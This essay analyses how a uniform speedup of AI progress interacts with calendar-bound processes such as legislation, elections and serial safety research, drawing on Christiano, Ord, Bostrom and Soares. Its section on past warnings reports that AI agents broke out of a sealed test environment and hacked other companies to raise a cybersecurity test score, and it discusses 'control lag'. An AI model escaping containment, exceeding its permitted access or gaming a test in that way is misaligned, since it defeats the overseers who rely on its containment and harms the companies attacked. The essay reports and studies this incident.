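# What Is Lost When AI Progress Speeds Up and Other Processes Keep Calendar Time

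## What a uniform speedup is, and how other processes respond to it

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, but much of it also speeds up AI progress. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes the model easier to sell, and the sales attract investment that brings more capable models sooner. A researcher deciding whether to work on such a method therefore has to consider what the world would lose if the work made all AI advances, both safety results and dangerous capabilities, arrive weeks or months earlier.

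Some people think almost nothing is lost when AI progress speeds up, since dangers and remedies still arrive in the same order. Others point to processes outside AI research that also take time, such as a parliament passing a law or a utility building a power line. Who is right depends on how these processes respond to the speedup, and they respond quite differently from one another.

Any one contribution speeds AI up by only a small amount. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) guessed that his part in this and in early language-model training had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He thought this did little harm because so little work on reducing risk went on in any given week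 of 2018. Readers disputed the size of the effect. One commenter argued that ChatGPT, which owed much of its success to RLHF, had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. A reply put the delay from not releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The people who made these estimates all said they were guesses. But if a hundred people each bring AI forward by three days, the total is most of a year, which is large enough to concern people other than the researchers themselves.

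### Shift and rate increase

A uniform speedup makes every kind of AI research, including safety research, reach its results earlier. It can be a *shift*, which moves all future AI milestones earlier by the same number of months, or a *rate increase*, which makes all AI progress faster by the same constant factor. A milestone due *t* months from today would arrive *t* − *s* months from today after a shift of *s* months, and *t*/*k* months from today after a rate increase of factor *k*. The two cases differ mainly in how they affect the gaps between milestones. Two models that would have appeared a year apart still appear a year apart after a shift of any size, but they appear six months apart if the rate doubles.

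The philosopher Toby Ord draws the same distinction for the whole of human history in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of humanity's condition against time, and calls shifting the entire future curve to the left an "advancement" and compressing it horizontally a "speed-up". With a speed-up of 1%, people would achieve in 100 years what would otherwise have taken them 101. Ord's curve includes everything, even institutions and moral progress, whereas a uniform speedup of AI research applies only to AI research. The disagreement is about which other processes don't speed up with it.

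Ord also points out that if someone would eventually have set off the faster progress anyway, setting it off now only brings its start forward, so what looked like a speed-up is really an advancement. This is probably true of most individual research results. Christiano, for example, held that other people would certainly have developed RLHF at some point. Someone who does such work early advances progress by at most their lead over the next person who would have done it.

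Ord draws the curve as jumping instantly to its new level, but presumes that in reality it would climb there over a period roughly as long as the shift itself. A six-month shift therefore begins with a burst of faster progress, after which the old pace resumes. Milestones after the burst stay the same distance apart, but a milestone before the burst and one after it end up closer together, which matters a great deal for warnings.

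### Fixed-date, triggered and AI-paced processes

A process is *calendar-bound* if its duration in months does not shrink when AI progress speeds up. A *fixed-date process* is a calendar-bound process that starts and proceeds on its own dates, whatever AI does. For example, Americans elect a new House of Representatives in November of every even-numbered year. A *triggered process* is also calendar-bound, but it starts when somebody notices an AI event and then takes a set time, as when a legislature drafts a law after a new product has alarmed the public. An *AI-paced process* speeds up in step with AI progress, so it loses nothing in a uniform speedup. The automated testing of new models by slightly older ones comes close to this.

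In practice, a triggered process starts only when somebody notices the trigger, and people may notice late or never. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider how societies might cope with AI that does research by itself and so makes technology advance very fast. They worry that if each advance is modest, no consensus may form that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing on a trigger point in advance, such as the moment when AI has automated half of the labour of machine-learning researchers. This would start the response on time, though it would not make the response itself any faster.

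MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science far more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. A uniform speedup is therefore an idealisation. It is useful because it assumes that safety research keeps up perfectly, which is the most favourable assumption for the optimist, and so isolates the loss that remains even then.

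### A warning, a danger and a response

Suppose the first usable warning of some danger comes at month 24. For instance, a test might show that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The danger itself arrives at month 60, when such models are cheap and widespread. The *response window*, the time between the first usable warning and the danger, is 36 months. The response is a law and an agency to enforce it. This takes 30 months from the warning, so the agency is ready at month 54, with 6 months to spare.

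With a 6-month shift, the warning comes at month 18 and the danger at month 54. The response also starts earlier and finishes at month 48, still 6 months before the danger. The optimist is right about triggered processes of this kind, because a shift doesn't reduce that margin.

At a rate increase of 1.25, however, the response is late. The warning comes at month 19.2 (24 divided by 1.25) and the danger at month 48 (60 divided by 1.25), so the window shrinks from 36 months to 28.8. The response still takes 30 months, so it finishes 1.2 months too late. In general, a triggered response is in time only if the rate increase is below the length of the original window divided by the length of the response, which here is 36/30, or 1.2. A response that took 12 months would be in time at any rate increase below threefold. Even a modest speedup can therefore make a slow response late. If the response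 had been AI-paced, it would have taken 24 months instead of 30 and finished 4.8 months before the danger, and no rate increase could have made it late.

A speedup is worst for processes tied to a fixed date. Suppose the response to a danger must wait for something that ends at month 57 regardless of AI, such as the term of a government that refuses to act. Without a speedup, the danger comes at month 60, which leaves 3 months to spare. The 6-month shift brings the danger forward to month 54, making the response 3 months late. The rate increase brings it forward to month 48, making the response 9 months late. A shift removes its full length from the time available, but a rate increase removes more time the further away the danger is. A factor of 1.25 removes a fifth of whatever time remains, which is 12 months out of 60 but only 2 out of 10. With only 3 months to spare, a rate increase of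 little more than 5% would make the response late.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a related condition, "control lag", in which consequential changes to deployed AI systems follow one another faster than people can assess and respond to each one. A rate increase pushes the world towards control lag by shortening the interval between changes, while a shift leaves the interval unchanged once its initial burst is over. The paper cautions that control lag does not by itself prove that safeguards fail, since existing restrictions may happen to cover the new system, or its maker may hold it back until a response is ready. The months in the example therefore measure exposure to a danger, not how much harm results.

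### Warnings that have already happened

The favourable result for triggered processes assumes that the warning has not yet come, because only a future warning can move earlier along with the danger.

If the warning came six months ago, with the same 36-month window and 30-month response, the danger is due at month 30 and the response will be ready at month 24, which leaves a margin of 6 months. A 6-month shift brings the danger forward to month 24 but doesn't move the response, so the whole margin disappears. A rate increase of 1.25 has the same effect here, since 30 divided by 1.25 is also 24. Once under way, a triggered process behaves like a fixed-date process and loses time equal to the full shift. Warnings due very soon are an intermediate case. A warning due at month 4 can move forward by at most four months, so a 6-month shift still shortens the response window by two months.

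This is arguably the case that matters most for AI in late 2026, because so many of the responses now in progress were prompted by past warnings. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies, all to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. For anyone who responded by drafting rules or rebuilding defences, the time available began in July. Faster AI progress from now on could bring the next, worse incident sooner, but it cannot give those people an earlier start.

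On a short schedule, such processes would leave some work unfinished. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* sketches a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. In that world, governments and industries other than software have adopted AI only to a limited extent, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research, and there is no binding international agreement on transformative AI. It is uncertain whether another six months would have produced wider adoption, a major investment or an agreement. A calendar-bound process can also use its extra months badly.

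### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse use history to illustrate what happens when technology speeds up but people do not. They imagine the discoveries, inventions and upheavals of the century from 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. People first walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts roughly seven months. Thirty newly independent states write their constitutions within one year.

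The nuclear decisions are the most telling examples. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. On a Soviet submarine whose captain believes war has begun, the officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to win his argument against firing a nuclear torpedo. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations. He wrote that if those involved had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks."

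If every process had sped up tenfold, including diplomats' thinking, the same history would have played out faster and nothing else would have changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but they object that human thought, learning and conversation are hard to speed up and that many institutions keep rigid schedules, so speeding up technology amounts to slowing down whatever does not speed up with it. They restate the thought experiment so that technology advances from 1925 to 2025 just as it did, but everybody is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of an ordinary waking day.

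This is a tenfold speedup, compared with 1.25 in the example above, and it would cut the 36-month response window to 3.6 months. The picture of the short waking day illustrates the loss of attention well, but it understates the loss for processes with fixed dates. Americans with short waking days would still vote in fifty House elections over a century, while the compressed decade has room for five. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that accelerated progress would bring distinctive difficulties, which AI advisers to decision-makers might partly ease. They don't claim that it would be worse than ordinary progress.

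Well before the present AI systems, the legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote in 2011 of a milder form of this mismatch, a "pacing problem" for regulators who face successive waves of technical change arriving at an exponential pace. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applies the idea to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. It also gives an example of a problem that the margins above leave out, which is that a response can be ready in time but designed for an earlier state of the technology. Some current rules decide which models need stricter risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which may make such thresholds less effective.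 If important changes come every six months, five of them occur during a 30-month drafting process. A shift that begins and ends before the drafting starts leaves that number at five, while a rate increase by a factor of 1.25 raises it to more than six.

### The speedup at issue in 2026

The change that matters to a single researcher is usually a shift, but the public argument of 2026 is about the rate. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, so that society would have the option of gaining time. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief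 executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point on a podcast after the July hacking incident, saying that the rate of development may have to come down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) reproduces a forecast by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond that implies a speedup of roughly 90 to 180 times. Hammond argues that human frictions used to leave time between model releases for researchers to probe a new model and for everyone else to adapt. Once AI research is fully automatic, he expects an improvement that used to take three to six months to arrive at least every 24 hours. At that rate, the 36-month window would shrink to about six to twelve days, a timescale on which no legislature and hardly any other human institution works.

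The available measurements are much less extreme. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power only if each one-unit gain on an index of AI capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since the launch of coding agents is about 9%, and rising. On these figures the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though they say the uncertainty is vast. Calendar-bound processes can fall behind well below that threshold. AI assistance could make research a quarter faster without setting off runaway feedback, and a speedup of that size was enough to make the 30-month response late.

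Ord's caution also applies here. If several companies are about to automate AI research, the one that does so three months before its rivals shifts progress earlier by about three months, however fast progress is afterwards. Changing the rate of progress would require something that binds all the companies, which is why the signatories addressed a government and asked for an international effort.

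## The argument that a uniform speedup costs little

The argument predates the dispute over RLHF and was not originally about AI in particular. Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, held that faster progress changes when humanity reaches its destination but not where that destination is. He developed this further in 2014, in response to a view he often met among academics, philanthropists and engineers. They reasoned that science, technology and economic growth have made life much better so far, so anyone who adds to them does a great deal of good. Christiano agreed about the past and the next few generations but objected about the very long run. His objection goes roughly as follows.

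The first premise is that technical and economic progress must eventually level off, so speeding it up will not make people in the distant future better off.

Premise 2: Almost every danger that could permanently damage humanity's future comes from human activity and arrives when technology reaches a certain level rather than on a certain date.

Premise 3: The remedies for these dangers come from the same progress, so speeding everything up brings both forward at almost the same rate.

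The conclusion is that speeding up all progress makes little difference to how the long run turns out, though speeding up some kinds relative to others may matter a lot.

Christiano based his claim that growth will level off on a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. If growth continued at a hundredth of its present rate for even a hundredth of the time the sun has left, every atom in the galaxy would have to be worth far more than the whole of modern society. Growth must therefore nearly stop at some point, and people who live long afterwards gain nothing if it stops a century earlier. In Christiano's example, replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant to live through, but after that all the same things would have happened, a hundred years sooner.

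The claim about dangers rests on how slowly natural threats arise compared with human-made ones. The sun will take billions of years to burn out and large asteroids strike very rarely, while human activity has measurably warmed the climate in less than two centuries. Christiano thought that most of the ways things could go irrevocably wrong depended on technologies nobody had yet built.

He also considered the reply that a fast-growing society might cope better with each new danger. Wealth may well help a society cope, but a society that reaches a given level of technology in 2050 is about as rich as it would have been on reaching that level in 2060, so wealth is no reason to hurry. The pace itself could help or hurt, but he thought this hard to establish from history and did not treat it as a primary consideration. Any loss that occurs because some processes keep calendar time is an effect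 of pace, so he largely left it unexamined in his 2014 argument.

Christiano concluded that *differential progress*, speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others, is about ten times as important as progress in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced a narrower version, "differential technological development", in 2002, and later writers extended it beyond technology, as Convergence Analysis recounts. Christiano used AI as his example. He wrote that faster AI progress would hugely benefit the present generation, but that a better understanding of where AI is heading probably matters more, because it makes a bad outcome less likely instead of only changing when the outcome arrives.

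### Dangers with dates of their own

A commenter objected that the timing of some dangers, such as an asteroid, a supervolcano or a hostile visit from aliens, doesn't depend on technological progress. Humanity's chances depend on how advanced its technology is when one arrives. Such events are very rare, but given enough time one of them is certain. General progress helps against these dangers, and it helps more the sooner it comes.

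Christiano accepted the logic but disputed the size of the risk, putting all these dangers together at less than 0.01% a year. The commenter answered that this is not small, since it adds up to nearly 10% over a thousand years. Christiano pointed out that the thousand-year total is the wrong figure for judging a speedup. Suppose humanity stays vulnerable until it reaches some level of technology a thousand years from now. Speeding up progress by one year cuts the vulnerable period to 999 years, which removes one year's risk, or 0.01%. The reduction would be about the same if the period were 200 years or 5,000. A speedup of one week lowers the risk by about two in a million.

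The commenter largely conceded this but objected that, in practice, people have often sped up progress, while it was unclear to him that anybody had deliberately steered it. Christiano thought research on better institutions and decision-making had already had some successes. This disagreement matters for how people should spend their effort, but it doesn't make an unsteered speedup any more harmful.

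### If humanity's future has an end

Toby Ord reached a less comfortable result in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), which considers a burst that advances everything, from science to moral norms, by one year. Economists usually assume that the future is endless, and they usually count such a burst as a lasting gain because quality of life tends to rise and people would reach each level a year sooner. Ord instead assumes that the future will end and asks what determines when.

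The date of humanity's end might be set by something unrelated to progress, such as the sun burning out or an asteroid strike. A one-year speedup then doesn't change the date, so people skip a year at today's quality of life and get an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher. Or progress itself might set the date, for example if some invention kills everyone soon after its discovery. The end then also comes a year sooner, so people skip a year at today's quality and get nothing in exchange. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

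The loss in the second case does not depend on how fast life improves. Let *q*(*t*) be the quality of life *t* years from now and *E* the number of years until the end. Without the burst, total quality of life is the area under *q* from 0 to *E*. The burst replaces *q*(*t*) with *q*(*t* + 1). If the end date is fixed, the total becomes the area from 1 to *E* + 1, which loses the first year but gains the year after *E*. If the end also comes a year sooner, the total becomes the area from 1 to *E*, which only loses the first year. The better years cannot make up for this loss because they are the same years as before, arriving a year earlier.

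Suppose there are ten years left, and quality rises from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last, for a total of 55. If the end date stays fixed, the burst raises quality to 2 in the first year and 11 in the last, for a total of 65. If the end date moves a year earlier, there are only nine years, with quality rising from 2 to 10, for a total of 54.

Ord thinks both kinds of ending are very plausible and does not say which is more likely. He includes nuclear war, exhausted resources and accumulated bureaucracy among the endings that progress could bring closer, but insists that he is not calling progress bad. If Christiano is right that the serious dangers come from people, then advancing everything by a year is a loss, but a small one. Skipping one year of a million-year future loses a millionth of it, whereas raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point would be worth ten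 thousand years.

By the same arithmetic, a very small increase in risk would defeat the argument. If bringing AI forward by a year also raised the chance of losing the million years by a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be a hundred years, or a hundred times the skipped year. Anyone optimistic about AI speedups therefore has to show that the chance of catastrophe stays almost exactly the same.

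### How much ChatGPT accelerated AI

Christiano applied this reasoning to his own career in a footnote to his 2023 post on RLHF. He guessed that between 2017 and 2020 he was among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten, and that he sped progress up by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of three years is a little over three days, which fits his estimate of "a few days". The footnote also discussed the moment when ChatGPT showed investors and the public what language models could do. He thought that bringing such a moment forward by a week did no major harm and might even have helped.

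Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated in a comment that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment. He argued that ChatGPT differed little from the older model GPT-3 except for RLHF, and that it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that RLHF had improved the model only modestly. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because people had not noticed how good the models already were. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

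Habryka then explained how he reached his figure. He guessed that total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, thought it could vary by about half from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to the success of particular products. That put the variation due to products at $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of it. He thought this was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. When analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

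Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment. He estimated that a lasting 2% to 5% increase in investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that without the ChatGPT release it would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka put the acceleration at 8 to 16 weeks. He believed that the new money went more directly towards the most powerful systems than most AI investment did, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as effective. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had completely changed the race between companies.

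They never settled how much of this was due to RLHF. Habryka saw Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, as a natural test. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Even on the highest of these estimates, the most successful AI product of its time moved the arrival of powerful AI by less than four months.

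### Small gains on a steep curve

The AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It first objected to the idea that somebody else would soon have done the same work, because few researchers work at the frontier and they can overlook useful ideas for a long time. For instance, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew for a few years that a model does better when it writes out its reasoning step by step. Once the trick became widely known, companies began training models to do it, and capabilities rose significantly. If that is typical, a person who publishes such an idea may be years rather than days ahead of the next person to discover it.

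Conjecture's second objection was that a small gain early on an exponential curve makes the first lethal system arrive much earlier. It illustrated this with a hypothetical graph of two curves that start close together and end far apart. Such a graph doesn't by itself support the objection, because two curves can move further apart in capability while staying the same distance apart in time. Suppose an index of AI capability doubles every year, and a discovery raises it by 5% today. The index is now where it would otherwise have been in 26 days. Ten years later, the difference in capability is about a thousand times larger, but the higher curve is still only 26 days ahead, because it is the same curve started earlier. The gain in time grows only if the discovery also raises the growth rate, for example by drawing in companies that would otherwise have stayed out, which is what Habryka feared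 about ChatGPT.

Conjecture made a stronger argument when it warned that the contributions of many researchers would quickly add up. Each researcher's claim that others would have done the work anyway is true only because the others keep working. If a hundred researchers all stopped, they would delay the work by much more than the sum of the delays each could cause alone. The two sides also disagreed about whether holding back creates an overhang, since Conjecture regarded using up spare potential as just another way of advancing capabilities.

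### Which week is lost

Christiano measured the harm of losing a week by the protective work done in that week, which in 2018 was very little. The harm therefore depends on which week is lost, and that depends on what makes protective work grow.

Protective work might grow because AI improves, as each impressive new model alarms more people and some of them take up the work. A speedup in 2018 would then bring the alarm forward along with the danger, and the world would lose a week of 2018, when few people were doing protective work, much as Ord's listener misses an early track. But protective work might also grow with calendar time, as when universities train a certain number of new specialists each year or an agency's budget rises every spring. In that case, the speedup leaves the work done in 2018 unchanged and removes the last week before the danger arrives, when more people are doing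 protective work than ever.

The loss can be much larger if protective work grows with the calendar than if it grows with AI. Suppose 100 people do protective work in 2018 and 10,000 will be doing it just before the danger. A one-week speedup in 2018 loses 100 person-weeks if the work grows with AI, and 10,000 if it grows with the calendar. Christiano's footnote fits the lower figure. Forethought points out that longer timelines give people concerned about AI more time to build up their resources and understanding before the critical period, which is closer to the higher figure.

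Even if protective work grows entirely with AI, the few days of acceleration that Christiano considered harmless in 2018 would do more harm now. By his own reasoning, a one-week speedup removes a week of work at its current level, and many more people now work on the problem, including those responding to the July 2026 break-out by OpenAI's agents. The loss would be larger still in a year if the effort keeps growing.

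An early product launch is different from an early research result. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If it had held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, much of the underlying research would still have gone on, but legislators would have noticed it a few months later than they did. To the extent that the launch alarmed people sooner without bringing later models forward, it lengthened the response window. This is a reason to take seriously Christiano's suggestion that an early wake-up may have been useful. But the launch also attracted money, which sped up research.

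### The risks of waiting and the risks of arriving

The argument so far is that little is lost in a uniform speedup. Anyone recommending one also has to show that arriving sooner has a benefit. One possible benefit is a shorter wait, since waiting may itself be dangerous.

A *state risk* comes from remaining in a certain state, so it grows with the time spent there. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new state, and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. A speedup shortens humanity's exposure to asteroids. If the speedup is uniform, it doesn't change the danger of the transition to advanced AI, because the same safety work is done before the transition.

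Most proposals to hurry or delay AI would change both the risk from AI and the background risk, so people have to weigh one against the other. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) does this for humanity as a whole. In the model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a successful transition by a larger proportion than the background risk lowers it. If the background risk were only the 0.01% a year that Christiano allowed for natural dangers and aliens, waiting a year would be worthwhile even if it improved the odds very slightly. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational, and he noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

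Bostrom himself judged in 2014 that the risks of staying in the pre-AI world were low compared with the step risk of AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book. The guide also gives a dissenting view from Kenzi Amodei, based on the absence of any visible alien civilisation. Something seems to stop life from spreading across the stars, and it is probably not runaway AI, since an AI that took over its home planet and expanded would be as visible as its makers. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it may therefore be some other danger that comes before advanced AI, which would be a reason to hurry. The inference is weak because the obstacle may equally lie in the past, for instance in the origin of life.

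### What people alive today stand to gain

The benefit is much larger if one counts only people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. He hopes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore argues that developing it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

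In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if success extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60.

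A launch can usually be delayed, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk of failure. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is after 3.2 years, when the risk is about 10%. If it removes only 5% a year, waiting brings too little benefit, and it is best to launch at once. If it removes 90% a year, the best time is after 1.3 years, when little of the risk remains. In this model, a long delay is best only when the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace.

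Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest in the weeks and months after a system capable of human-level work across the board first exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. So it can be best to hurry to that point and then pause before full deployment. In one entry in his results, where the system would take five years to arrive by default, the best launch date is 1.3 years away. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, hurrying through the first stage means losing some of the safety work people would have done in it. A uniform speedup avoids this loss because it speeds up the safety work too.

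His figures also show how much extra danger would cancel the benefit. At his death rate, about 1.2% of people die during a six-month wait. If superintelligence would otherwise have a 90% chance of going well, getting it six months sooner is better for people now alive as long as the speedup adds less than about 1.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. This limit favors speed because his death rate is higher than the actual one. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With the actual death rate, the limit is about 0.3 percentage points.

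For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-run survival, the limit is far lower. Ordinary deaths during the wait, however terrible, do not threaten the species, so only the background risk of a permanent catastrophe counts in favour of hurrying. If that risk is 0.01% a year, the limit for a six-month wait is 0.005 percentage points. Including nuclear war and other man-made dangers would raise the limit, perhaps by a lot, but it would have to rise sixtyfold to match the limit for people now alive.

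Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of existing people. In comments on the forum version, he said he would not argue that this is the correct stance or the one he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65, is one of the people whose interests Bostrom weighs. The two disagree partly about values, but also about how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

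### Whether everything that matters moves with AI

A uniform speedup guarantees only that AI research, including safety research, happens sooner. To conclude that little is lost, one also has to assume that everything else that lowers the danger speeds up with it or makes no difference. Christiano could assume this in 2014 because he was discussing all kinds of progress together. Ord also considered advancing everything together, and noted that if only some kinds of progress advanced, the rest might hold them back.

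When only AI research speeds up, the optimist's argument can become an argument against the speedup. AI then moves ahead relative to parliaments, schools and power grids, so a speedup that is uniform within AI research is differential progress for the world as a whole. Ord points out that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably worse than advancing everything. He suggests favouring moral and institutional progress, which a faster AI industry does not obviously bring.

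Christiano (2013) helps to test the assumption in *Taxonomy of change* by separating the changes that happen over a year, including technological progress, new infrastructure, social and political change, and progress in philosophy. Some of these may speed up soon after AI does, others may speed up late or not at all, and some may need a head start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reforming slow-moving institutions as an example of work that is feasible only if people begin before AI takes over research.

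Some researchers already plan for a world that does not keep up with AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to slow AI research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Its researchers expect only to delay superintelligence until the world is ready, not to prevent it. A delay that long makes sense if the preparations run on calendar time, because if they all moved with AI, the world would be no more ready for superintelligence in 2040 than if it came sooner.

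Some researchers hold that part of safety research needs years of work done in sequence, even though the assumption of a uniform speedup should be most secure for this field. A uniform speedup accelerates safety research by definition.

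## Safety research that needs years in sequence

Whether safety research can keep up depends on where the extra speed comes from. If AI progress speeds up because companies hire more people and buy more chips, safety research keeps up only if people and chips can speed it up too. *Serial research* has steps that must follow one another, so adding researchers does not shorten it. For example, a mathematician may have to answer one question before she can ask the next. *Parallel research* can be split into pieces that many people work on at the same time.

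Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, turned this into a toy model in 2022. The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Soares supposed that making AGI safe would take 1,000 person-years of research. People could divide 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each require 25 years of work in sequence. Four people could work on the pieces at the same time, but nobody could finish one in less than 25 years.

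If AGI is 26 years away, the safety work finishes with a year to spare. Suppose a research project immediately completes all 900 divisible person-years but also brings AGI forward by two years. AGI then arrives after 24 years, when each serial piece still needs another year, so the safety work fails with 996 of its 1,000 person-years complete. Speeding up AI progress by just over 4% would be enough to cause the same failure, because 26 divided by 1.04 is 25.

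Because the model fixes the date of AGI, a shift of eleven months does no harm while a shift of thirteen months loses everything. If AGI is instead equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 40 years from now, the serial work has a 75% chance of being ready in time, and each year of shift lowers that chance by five percentage points. A six-month shift lowers it by 2.5 points, about eight times the increase in risk that would cancel the benefit to people now alive in Bostrom's model. The few days that Christiano thought he had contributed would lower it by about 0.04 points.

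All of this depends on the figure of 25 years, which Soares made up for illustration but considered optimistic. He had in mind work like Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thought required someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts. He also thought that fields often form around slightly wrong concepts and then need a new generation that has learned the techniques but is young enough to see the problem afresh. If safety research needs three such rounds, even many brilliant newcomers will not complete them in the few years Soares expected to remain once an early form of AGI exists.

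He did not think all safety research is like this. Many people can work in parallel to observe how existing models behave, whereas a theory of minds and their goals probably has to develop step by step. So he was more tolerant of theoretical work that might speed up AI than of experimental work that might do the same, because the theoretical work at least advanced the part that has to be done in sequence.

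One reader pointed out that the model leaves out whatever serial work is needed to build AGI. If there is a lot of it, safety researchers who speed up only the work that can be done in parallel hardly bring AGI closer. Another reader suggested that nobody has to complete a theory of safety before AGI arrives. Practical methods that are good enough for the next generation of systems might be sufficient, if those systems then help people improve the methods for the generation after.

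### The 2013 debate on economic growth

The idea is older than the toy model. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a stagnating economy might be good news. He expected friendly AI (FAI) to require mathematics and insight, with each step building on the last, whereas developers could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces and a lot of computing power. He thought growth would bring more money to both projects, but that the unfriendly one could make better use of it. Yudkowsky would have preferred unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035. He did not recommend trying to slow the economy, since he thought such efforts would achieve very little.

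In the comments, the cryptographer Wei Dai put numbers on a related argument. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and people do 10 units a year towards unfriendly AI and 1 unit towards friendly AI. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35 years. (With continuous growth, the work done after *t* years is 10 × (e^(0.05*t*) − 1)/0.05 units, which reaches 1,000 just before year 36.)

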